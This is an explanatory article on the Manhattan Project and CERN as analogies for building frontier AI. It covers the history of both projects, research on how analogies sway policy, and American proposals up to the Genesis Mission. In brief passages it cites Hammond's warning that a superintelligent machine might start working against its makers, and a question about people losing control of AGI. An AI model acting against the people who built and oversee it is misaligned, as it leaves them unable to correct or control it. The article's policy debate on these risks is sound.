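# The Manhattan Project and CERN as models for developing frontier AI

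## What the two projects were, and what it means to compare AI to them

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded by treaty in 1954. Both come up regularly in arguments about who should build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), which is now mostly the work of private companies. People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually want one country, in practice the United States, to concentrate money, talent and state authority on reaching advanced AI before a rival does. People who call for a "CERN for AI" want several countries to fund a common laboratory and share what it produces.

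People use both phrases loosely. Some speakers who invoke the Manhattan Project mean little more than urgency or a very large budget. The US Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). That line leaves open what anyone would build. "CERN for AI" also has several meanings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early call for one in 2017. He wanted results shared worldwide, a large staff from many disciplines and substantial funding for basic research, as Stix (2021) reports in an overview of European AI policy. In other proposals with the same name, the laboratory would build models to rival those of the big companies, or work on safety.

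### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Policy writers often include danger in the definition. For example, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for highly capable models whose abilities could threaten public safety. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best human experts at virtually all of those tasks. Some writers use a slightly stricter definition. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, for instance, defines it as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field.

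Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model's output fits the data. *Compute* is the computing work used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and an *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download. Hatz, drawing on earlier work on compute, notes that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A state that stole a bomb design still had to make the plutonium, whereas someone who steals the weights has the finished model and needs only chips to run it.

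### The Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists soon saw that a chain of such splittings might release energy fast enough to make a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, in a letter drafted by Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. American work stayed small until the summer of 1942, when the Army Corps of Engineers created a new district to take over construction and named it the Manhattan Engineer District, after its first headquarters in New York. In September the Army gave command of the whole effort to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon.

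Groves had one goal, which was to build a working bomb in time to matter in the war. The bottleneck was producing the explosive material. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and nobody knew which way of separating it would work on an industrial scale, so the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee tried several at once. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, the other possible explosive. At Los Alamos, in the mountains of New Mexico, Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the weapons. An effort like this, which spends heavily and follows several routes in parallel to finish sooner, is called a crash programme. Industrial firms built and ran most of the plants under contract, and security rules kept nearly all the workers from learning what the plants were for. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan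 Project for AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the scientists with the breakthroughs and the Army with the secret cities, guards and logistics that let them work, and argues that the Army should play that part again.

The Manhattan Project tested its first device, which used plutonium, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, after Germany had surrendered in May. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and laboratories at the start of 1947.

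The race against Germany turned out to be one-sided. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against rushing to build a bomb in June 1942, after his armaments chief and his physicists estimated that it would take three to four years, too late to affect the war. Groves took command of the Manhattan Project three months later. The fear in Washington was real, but anyone who cites the project as a lesson in winning races has to account for the fact that Germany had already dropped out.

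### CERN

By the late 1940s Europe had lost many of its physicists to the United States. Some had gone as refugees before the war, and others left afterwards for better-equipped laboratories. The field had also come to depend on accelerators, machines that smash high-energy particles into targets, and the next generation of these cost more than most European countries could pay alone. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint laboratory in December 1949. Six months later Isidor Rabi, an American who had advised Los Alamos, proposed a resolution supporting regional laboratories of this kind at UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science. In 1952 European governments set up a provisional council, the Conseil Européen pour la Recherche Nucléaire, and the laboratory that followed kept the acronym CERN.

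Twelve states adopted the convention in mid-1953, and it came into force in September 1954, once enough of them had ratified it. They were Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. This membership was unusual for the time, since it included West Germany nine years after the war and placed communist Yugoslavia alongside members of NATO. The convention limits the laboratory to non-military research and requires it to publish its results. A Council governs the laboratory, appoints its director-general and approves its programme and budget. Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council and has one vote, regardless of how much it pays.

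CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while most of the scientists who use them work for universities and institutes elsewhere. Its first machine started up in 1957. The current one, the Large Hadron Collider, is a ring 27 kilometres around. In 2012 the teams working on it announced that they had found the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in 1964.

The two projects drew on the same physics and some of the same people. Niels Bohr, who advised Los Alamos during the war, afterwards hosted CERN's theory group in Copenhagen until 1957. People who contrast the two projects in debates about AI are therefore mostly contrasting institutions, meaning who paid, for what purpose and under what rules.

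### From shared features to unshared ones

A historical comparison turns into an argument when somebody uses the features that two cases share to infer a feature seen so far in only one of them. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, adopt a definition along these lines from the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong: events that agree in one respect may also agree in another. For the Manhattan Project the steps run roughly like this:

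1. In 1942 science had put a decisive weapon within reach, and an enemy might get it first.
2. The American state put money and talent behind the problem under a single command, and the United States got the bomb first.
3. Today science has put a decisive technology within reach, and a rival might get it first.
4. So a similar effort would get the United States there first.

The CERN argument has the same structure. European physics had outgrown national budgets and was losing physicists to America, and a shared laboratory reversed the decline. On this argument, European AI has the same problems, so a shared laboratory would solve them too.

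Neither conclusion follows logically. Each depends on the claim, usually unstated, that the shared features caused the result. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that the weakness lies in this form of reasoning itself, so choosing precedents more carefully would not remove it. In practice, people make the problem worse. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, cites an old complaint by the foreign policy scholar Robert Jervis that decision-makers pay attention to what happened and neglect why. In CERN's case, they would need to ask whether the laboratory flourished because states pooled their money, or because no company was competing for the same physicists and no government needed the results quickly. The lesson carries over to AI without further argument only if the pooled money was the reason.

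Saying that AI needs a Manhattan Project is different from saying that AI is like nuclear weapons. The first is a claim about how to organise work, and someone could accept it while denying that AI resembles a bomb. People tend to link the two claims because the project's name brings the bomb to mind. The institution and its subject are easier to separate with CERN, since hardly anyone thinks AI resembles the particles CERN studies. But modelling a proposal on CERN still implies that AI is basic science, with discoveries that countries can share without losing out.

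Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found fairly broad agreement on where the comparison holds and where it fails. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, could transform societies, matter to the balance of power, and have civilian and military uses. But AI is software and hard to detect, it moves faster, private companies lead its development, and nothing has yet produced a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

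Hatz's main argument is that such differences weaken the comparison less than critics suppose, because scholars mostly use it for purposes that do not depend on similarity. They draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary of deterrence and arms races, and for failures to learn from. They also use it to make bold proposals respectable, since governments in 1946 seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. This is a good defence of the scholarship, but not of slogans calling for a Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI. Those slogans call for transferring a policy directly from one field to the other, which Hatz notes in passing would demand close similarity.

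Another weakness is that each comparison rests on a single, successful case. An advocate who started from a project that missed its goal would predict something quite different. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, mentions one such project, the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American state programme for advanced AI. The Pentagon's research agency spent about a billion dollars on it between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of "machines that think", but did not build them. Stix offers two European models for large-scale AI research, CERN and the Human Brain Project. The latter set out in 2013 to simulate a whole human brain, faced an open revolt by neuroscientists within a year, and closed in 2023 without the simulation.

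### What policymakers use an analogy for

Khong's work explains why such comparisons appeal to people in office. For *Analogies at War* (1992), he used interviews and declassified documents to reconstruct how American officials decided to intervene in Vietnam. He concluded that they used historical analogies to reason about the decision as well as to justify it afterwards. Mumford quotes Khong's list of six tasks for which policymakers use analogies: to define the situation, judge the stakes, suggest a policy, predict whether it will succeed, judge whether it is right, and warn of its dangers. Advocates of each AI comparison use it for all six.

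| Task | Manhattan Project for AI | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A race with a rival state | A field too costly for one country, with talent leaving |
| Judge the stakes | National security, perhaps survival | Scientific and economic independence |
| Suggest a policy | One concentrated national effort | One laboratory under joint control |
| Predict success | A bomb three years after Groves took command | Seventy years of discoveries |
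| Judge its morality | Right, because the enemy would otherwise have it | Right, because everyone shares the results |
| Warn of dangers | Coming second | Fragmented effort and dependence on foreign companies |

As the table shows, each phrase is handy because its two or three words answer six questions. A listener who accepts the first answer tends to accept the other five without noticing. But agreeing that AI is a race doesn't commit someone to thinking that the state should run AI development, or that it should do so in secret.

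Critics also use the history in the last two rows, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Common Dreams' *No Manhattan Project AI* stresses that fear of a German bomb justified the scientists' work, that the threat had largely faded by the time the project was under way, and that wartime secrecy stifled their objections. In this account, the danger to fear is the arms race that followed the winner's success. Such reversals are common, since a famous event can support opposite policies depending on which part the speaker emphasizes. Mumford describes how opponents of the Iraq war cited Vietnam as a reason to leave, before President Bush cited it in 2007 as a reason to stay.

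Mumford proposes adding a seventh task to Khong's six, justifying an ideological position already held, and thinks it came to dominate after 2001. The Department of Energy's post fits that description better than it fits Khong's. It defines a contest, presents the stakes as high and predicts the winner, but suggests no policy that anyone could check against the history. The more detailed proposals do better because they specify which features to copy.

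### Maas's review of AI metaphors

AI has been compared to many things besides the two projects. Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what it is for (a weapon, an adviser) and what it does to the world (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk). Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) lists this taxonomy along with newer ones.

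Maas argues that metaphors affect policy at five points. They steer invention and investment, shape which disciplines study a technology, influence which of its effects reach the political agenda, frame the choice of remedies, and guide legislators and courts. For example, the American military spent more than a decade calling the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space, and this supported a larger military role in network security and the creation of a separate command. In the Soviet Union of the early 1950s, ideologues rejected the likeness between people and machines, which turned researchers away from thinking machines for decades. These are historical readings, and it is hard to tell how much the metaphors changed policy and how much they reflected interests that would have prevailed anyway. The one experiment that Maas cites on this point suggests modest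 effects. Readers who saw crime described as a "beast" were more likely to favour policing than those who saw it described as a "virus", but a majority of both groups favoured it.

Neither the Manhattan Project nor CERN is among the 55 entries in the collection, but each fits frames that are. The Manhattan Project fits AI as a "critical strategic asset", which Maas pairs with nuclear weapons and which draws attention to races between states and the spread of the technology. CERN fits AI as a field of science, which favours openness over control, and AI as a shared global good, which raises the question of who gets access. Neither project fits AI as a general enabling technology, like electricity. That frame draws attention to use across the whole economy and the distribution of the gains, which a central laboratory, national or shared, would not address.

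Maas accepts the use of analogies and doubts that people could give them up. On this view, an analogy can be more or less tenuous for a given purpose, but never simply wrong. The risk is that people who use one without noticing forget that other comparisons were possible, attribute traits to the technology that it lacks, and stop examining it on its own terms. Maas names CERN among the institutions whose use as a model brings in unexamined analogies, which then influence opinion on whether AI needs a new international body and whether one could work.

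### Whether the framing changes opinion

No published experiment seems to have tested either comparison directly by showing some people an argument for a "Manhattan Project for AI" or a "CERN for AI" and others the same proposal without the name. The nearest evidence is a survey experiment about an AI race, which the research centre GovAI published in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how all the American respondents first read that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about the good of all humanity.

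Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The nationalist article had little effect, possibly because the introduction had already told everyone, including the comparison group, that a race was on. The Hawking article also had little effect, even though its warning was nearly the same as the Musk article's, so the Musk result deserves some caution. Respondents did not treat investing more and cooperating as rival policies, since agreement with one was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the other (−0.05).

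A much smaller pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, measured expectations instead of preferences. Its 42 participants estimated the chance that the United States and China would move most AI research into a jointly monitored international project. Those who had read a scenario of AI-driven conflict put it at 20%, compared with 13% among those who hadn't. With so few participants, the difference could easily be noise.

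Framing can shift opinion on other AI issues. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly varied what 2,142 Americans read about AI and the environment. Those who read the optimistic version became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Blair and colleagues tested historical analogies in three experiments with 4,444 Americans, in which a president defended a foreign policy with or without an analogy. On average, the analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It was more persuasive than an appeal to gut feeling, but no more persuasive than other reasoned justifications such as expert advice. Nobody has shown that this carries over to AI. If it does, a leader who cites the Manhattan Project would gain some support, but might gain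 as much by giving another reasoned justification.

Ordinary polls provide some background on public opinion, but they cannot show how a phrase affects it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked voters several questions in more than one wording and found support for oversight in each. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead over China.

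Americans lean slightly towards the CERN model on who should be in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, and international scientific organisations came just ahead of national agencies. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was none of the options offered. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, although 72% of the whole sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten.

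By contrast, respondents who worried more about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. This worry had no measurable link with choosing a multinational partnership.

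## American calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, and what was launched under the name

Americans were calling for a Manhattan Project for AI by about 2018. The year before, China's State Council had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player. China has been the usual reason for such calls ever since. The people making them disagree widely about what the government should do, and what it eventually launched under the name is quite different from all of their proposals.

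### Hammond's project for safety

In May 2023, Politico published an influential early call, *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. Hammond warned that a superintelligent machine might start working against the people who made it. His call had little to do with China, and its urgency came from forecasts. Two years earlier, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had expected "weak" AGI, able to compete with a typical college graduate on most tasks, in about 2040. By the time of the essay they expected it in 2026, as Hammond pointed out in a follow-up post, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023).

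Hammond wanted the government to bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have them disclose their plans in confidence, and get them to agree on safety rules. The government would also build its own data centres, cut off from outside networks, and make the companies train and test their riskiest models there. The companies would have to do safety research together. Outside scientists would get access to large models to study how they work.

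Hammond's proposal borrows the Manhattan Project's secure site and pooled talent but leaves out the race. Hammond hoped to calm the competition among the companies. But a project to build AGI first would also need a guarded government facility where the leading companies train their most powerful models. Whoever inherited the facility could use it for that purpose with few other changes.

The call for a Manhattan Project on AI safety returned after Trump's re-election, this time with control of AI presented as part of staying ahead. *How Trump can make AI safe*, an opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, urged him to start a Manhattan Project for AI that reliably serves American interests and values, and promised that the country would keep its technological edge.

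### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a much larger audience in June 2024 with a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The chapter on government, *The Project*, is more a forecast than a proposal. Aschenbrenner expected officials in Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, after AI had begun to automate office work and had been shown to do something frightening, perhaps helping to make bioweapons. He predicted that a government AGI project would be under way by 2028 at the latest and that superintelligence would follow by 2030.

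Aschenbrenner imagined the project as a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI companies and the government, which would not require nationalisation. It would perhaps be set up through defence contracts, with the Pentagon treating it much as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that this arrangement would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since American companies make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. Congress as a whole and even the vice-president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, but he suggested in another footnote that the Senate should confirm the officials who run its successor.

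The case for a government project starts from the premise that superintelligence could make today's arsenals obsolete within a few years. If so, whoever controls it has something like an army, which democracies do not leave in the hands of chief executives. Aschenbrenner adds that no private company could protect its model weights from an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence, so a company that trained a superintelligence would in effect be handing it to Beijing. Competing companies would also struggle to slow down for safety, whereas a single project with a comfortable lead could give up some of that lead to proceed more carefully.

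The argument for a Manhattan Project depends mostly on the premise that AI will decide wars within a few years. Someone who doubts this can still worry about theft and safety, but can turn to ordinary remedies such as security standards and regulation. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation because he thinks it would be far too slow in a year when the situation changed every week, which assumes that such a year is coming.

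Aschenbrenner also appeals to history, mostly to the government's delays before it acted. After Einstein's letter of 1939, officials set up a committee on uranium, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. In 1941 the American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable for months, but the full effort began that December. Aschenbrenner saw the same pattern in the spring of 2020, when the United States dismissed Covid in February and had shut down by the end of March. He leaves out cases in which the government never acted, so these two are weak evidence of how likely it is to act on AI.

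The forecast is also hard to score because Aschenbrenner predicts a government project "in some form" and leaves the details open. A merged national laboratory in the desert would clearly count, but people could disagree about whether a very large defence contract would. The deadline for the forecast is 2028.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the product of a year's work, examines how the United States could set up and secure a Manhattan Project for AI. It starts from the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the country. If so, moving researchers to a secure site would come too late to protect what they already know, and vetting them would matter more than physical security.

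### The draft order of July 2024

A month after Aschenbrenner's essays, the Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described a draft executive order for a possible second Trump administration. The order would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. It also called for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and for "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure them against foreign adversaries.

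The Post's unnamed source said that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit run by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. A spokeswoman for the institute said the draft did not represent its official position, and the Trump campaign said that nothing was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of the campaign.

The plural changes the meaning, because several projects for military equipment amount to a procurement programme with an important-sounding name. The draft also pointed away from state control, since industry would lead even the bodies that checked its models. The Washington Post noted that higher military spending on AI would probably benefit companies such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI, which already had Pentagon contracts and whose executives had ties to the Republican Party.

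### The Commission's recommendation

The first formal proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 and which reports every year on how relations with China affect American security. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published that November, made 32 recommendations and singled out ten as the most important. The top recommendation called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

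The definition that follows has two parts that do not match. AGI systems are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part but not the second, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The ambiguity is awkward for a programme whose whole purpose is to acquire AGI, because nobody could say when it had finished.

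The commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with the money to pay for them. Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, but a company asked to build a data centre over several years wants a longer commitment. The commissioners also proposed that Congress direct the defence secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for national defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others.

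Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who later worked for some months in the Trump White House, examined the proposal in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* within days of its release. Ball explained that a DX rating would put federal agencies first in line for every chip Nvidia sells, for chips already running in American data centres, and for electrical transformers and anything else the project required, though it would not let the government seize private property. He thought this priority came close to command over the economic resources involved. The government would still have to buy what it wanted, so the extent of that command would depend on how much Congress was willing to spend.

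The recommendation doesn't specify a budget, a site, rules on secrecy or safety, or who would be in charge. The twelve commissioners approved the report unanimously, but they voted on the whole document, so it is hard to know how many of them cared much about this item. Some readers still took the vote as strong backing for the AGI project.

### Was China racing?

On the day the report came out, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, as Anna Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. His example of what government and industry might do together was faster permits for data centres, a much smaller undertaking than the Manhattan Project.

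The report's evidence on Chinese AI is in its third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024). It shows that the Chinese government badly wants to lead in AI and is spending accordingly. State-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion in ten years. Beijing planned to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025, and was building clusters of data centres in the western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. The chapter also cites Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, as an early example of a state-led technology drive.

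None of this shows a race to AGI. The 2017 plan, the closest thing to a declared national goal, aimed for a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030, a large but ordinary target for industrial policy. The chapter also describes Chinese model-building as dispersed. About 50 companies were developing models in mid-2024, and the head of Baidu, one of the biggest, complained that there were too many and that they were wasting computing power. A state running a crash programme would presumably have started by pooling their chips.

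According to the same pages, the United States was ahead in most of what AI needs. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman said Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind their American peers, while industry insiders told the New York Times the gap was at least one year. Some analysts disagreed, judging that two Chinese models had roughly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4 by June 2024, though OpenAI was about to move beyond that model. Censorship was another handicap for Chinese companies, which had to test a chatbot's political safety with between 20,000 and 70,000 questions before releasing it.

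The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation of a state programme is also in tension with its criticism of China's state-led approach. The Commission lists the "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's problems, and reports that most of the Chinese state's investment funds fall short of their ambitions because of bureaucracy and poor management. The commissioners could answer that American companies would do the work under contract, but they did not make that argument in the report.

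Ball found that in the report's nearly 800 pages, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear only in the recommendation, and he suspected that some of the authors had inserted it to test the public's reaction. Nobody with much technical knowledge seems to have checked the chapter, which credits OpenAI with a nonexistent model named "ChatGPT-3" and explains that generative models can "transmit algorithms into text". Although these errors don't prove anything about China's intentions, they suggest that the AI passages got little scrutiny before the commissioners put an AI project at the top of their list of recommendations.

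Ball also listed questions the report had not addressed. Would general-purpose models give a decisive military advantage, or would they be more like electricity, which every army needs but nobody thinks of as a weapon? Would the AI companies have to merge, and if so, who would choose between their technical approaches? Could their many foreign employees take part? Would the public get to use the result? Meanwhile, the US government was pursuing antitrust cases against some of the same companies and trying to break up Google, the largest owner of computing power in the world.

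Groves dealt with the question of technical approaches by paying for several at once. This worked because he knew what each one had to produce. The manager of an AGI project would have to decide, for example, whether to buy data centres for training ever larger models or for giving existing ones more computing time per answer. Ball doubted that the Department of Defense would choose well.

Ball also questioned the assumption that the United States would win a race between states. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China could build an enormous data centre in six months, perhaps near the Three Gorges Dam, and fill it with a million chips if the government decided to centralise them. The government had not done so, but an American project might persuade it to.

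### What the commissioners replied

Two commissioners defended the idea in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (February 2025). By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open-weight model close in ability to the best American ones, which made the gap between the two countries look smaller than it had in the report. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so its success was better evidence of Chinese engineers' ability than of a state programme.

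Michael Kuiken, who said he had put the idea to the other commissioners, gave a different kind of reason. He said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. His argument does not depend on evidence that China is racing. American officials reasoned similarly about Germany in 1942 and were wrong about their rival, though few people at the time thought the precaution foolish. But the same argument would justify a crash programme in any technology where a surprise would be harmful, and it does not help in choosing among them.

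Kuiken said that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also consisted of contracts with industry. Contractors did work at the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants, but on government land and at government expense, to make a product that only the government would own. The commissioners did not say whether the government or the companies would own the AI models.

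Axios also asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that the risks along the way would need discussion. The first part of his reply addresses which government should have AGI, but not whether people could control it. The other commissioner, Randall Schriver, said the administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation and that complacency worried him more.

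In March 2025, Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* reported on a policy paper in which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and others opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, largely because of how rival states might respond.

### Wright's "Manhattan Project 2"

Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, brought the comparison into official use on 28 February 2025, when he visited Oak Ridge, where the wartime plants had separated uranium. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* quotes him as saying that another technology of "immense import is hitting critical mass". He said it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race".

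The measures announced that day were modest compared with the language. Wright said that his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), the visit also launched a session in which more than 1,000 Energy Department scientists and OpenAI employees worked together, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended. The government would thus supply electricity and scientific problems while a company supplied the AI, whereas in 1943 the laboratories at the centre of the Manhattan Project developed the new technology themselves.

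In July Wright repeated the line in a post on X, which The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* quoted: "The AI race is the second Manhattan project." Taken literally, the line equates a race among companies with a government project.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order founding the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's full text in the Federal Register, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order names no other points of comparison, but officials also compared the programme in scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, as Lindsay McKenzie reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025).

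The Mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy is to build a platform that combines the supercomputers of its 17 national laboratories, cloud computing from companies and the federal government's scientific data, which the order describes as the largest such collection in the world. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of an experiment. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

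The order set a quick timetable:

- within 60 days, the energy secretary had to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields that included fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors;
- within 90 days, the computers available to the Mission, including those of industry partners;
- within 240 days, a review of laboratories where robots could carry out experiments under AI direction;
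- within 270 days, in August 2026, the department was to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

The order did not set a budget. Scientific American pointed this out at the time and noted that federal agencies had recently made deep cuts to research grants. The order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times. Zhang Zhipeng (2025) cited that count as a criticism in the South China Morning Post article *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, and called the Mission an unfunded mandate.

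That was fair in December 2025 but is less fair now. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, as Alina Maria Stan reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). The agencies had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. If all the money went to those projects, each would get about $18 million on average, which is a generous research grant but a tiny sum for a frontier AI company.

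On the same day Kratsios released a report that urged the government to move research funding away from universities and towards individual scientists and systems prepared for AI. Admirers of the Mission think this wider overhaul makes the name fit. Pippa Malmgren's *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project* (2026) predicts that the Mission will start a scientific revolution, and presents it as part of an effort to take control of science away from an entrenched bureaucracy. The Manhattan Project is an odd symbol for that effort, because much of the system that Kratsios wants to change grew out of the wartime partnership between Washington and the universities, whose most persuasive success was the bomb.

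By late 2026 the government had also started to write "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier documents had "AI". On the site SI.gov, titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. The change of term is not in itself a commitment to build AI far beyond human ability. The Genesis Mission appears on the site as an "SI-for-Science initiative" of 15 federal agencies, an order on exporting American AI products is now described as being about the "American SI Stack", and schoolchildren can enter a Presidential SI Challenge. The prize in this race also differs from the Commission's. According to the site, whoever builds the largest SI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the rewards. That makes the race a contest for market share, in which being first to a particular capability matters less.

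### The Genesis Mission beside the original

| Feature | Manhattan Project | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A bomb in time for the war | Superintelligence ahead of China | AGI ahead of China | Faster research on at least 20 challenges |
| Command | One Army general | One chain of command under the government | Left to the executive branch | Energy secretary and science adviser, across 15 agencies |
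| Secrecy | Few workers knew the purpose | Secure site, vetted staff | Not addressed | Security rules for sensitive data and users |
| Who builds the key technology | Government laboratories and contractors | Merged companies, with the government | Companies under contract | Companies, mostly outside the programme |

Many of the other differences between the Manhattan Project and the Genesis Mission follow from their different goals. Groves could judge any proposal by whether it would bring a bomb closer. The Genesis Mission has no such single test, because a better battery material and a better fusion reactor are separate achievements, and people disagree about how to measure scientific productivity. Its 278 projects are therefore unlike the parallel routes at Oak Ridge, where one method could replace another. A successful quantum computing project does not help a failed biotechnology project,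 except through any tools they share.

Authority is also divided. The energy secretary runs the Mission inside the Department of Energy, where he can set priorities. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through a council, and each agency keeps its own budget and legal duties. This arrangement may suit a broad research programme, but it gives nobody the power that Groves had to acquire land, build on it and move scientists there. Perhaps the nearest equivalent in AI is the Army's proposal, which CSIS supports, to develop data centres with private companies on unused land at its bases, leaving the AI work to others.

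The Genesis Mission is far more open than the Manhattan Project, whose existence the government kept secret. It began with a published order, and its annual reports must cover scientific publications and the participation of student researchers. Under the text in the Federal Register, officials are also to look for opportunities to work with other countries. Users must still be vetted, and classified or commercially sensitive data are strictly controlled, as they already were at the national laboratories.

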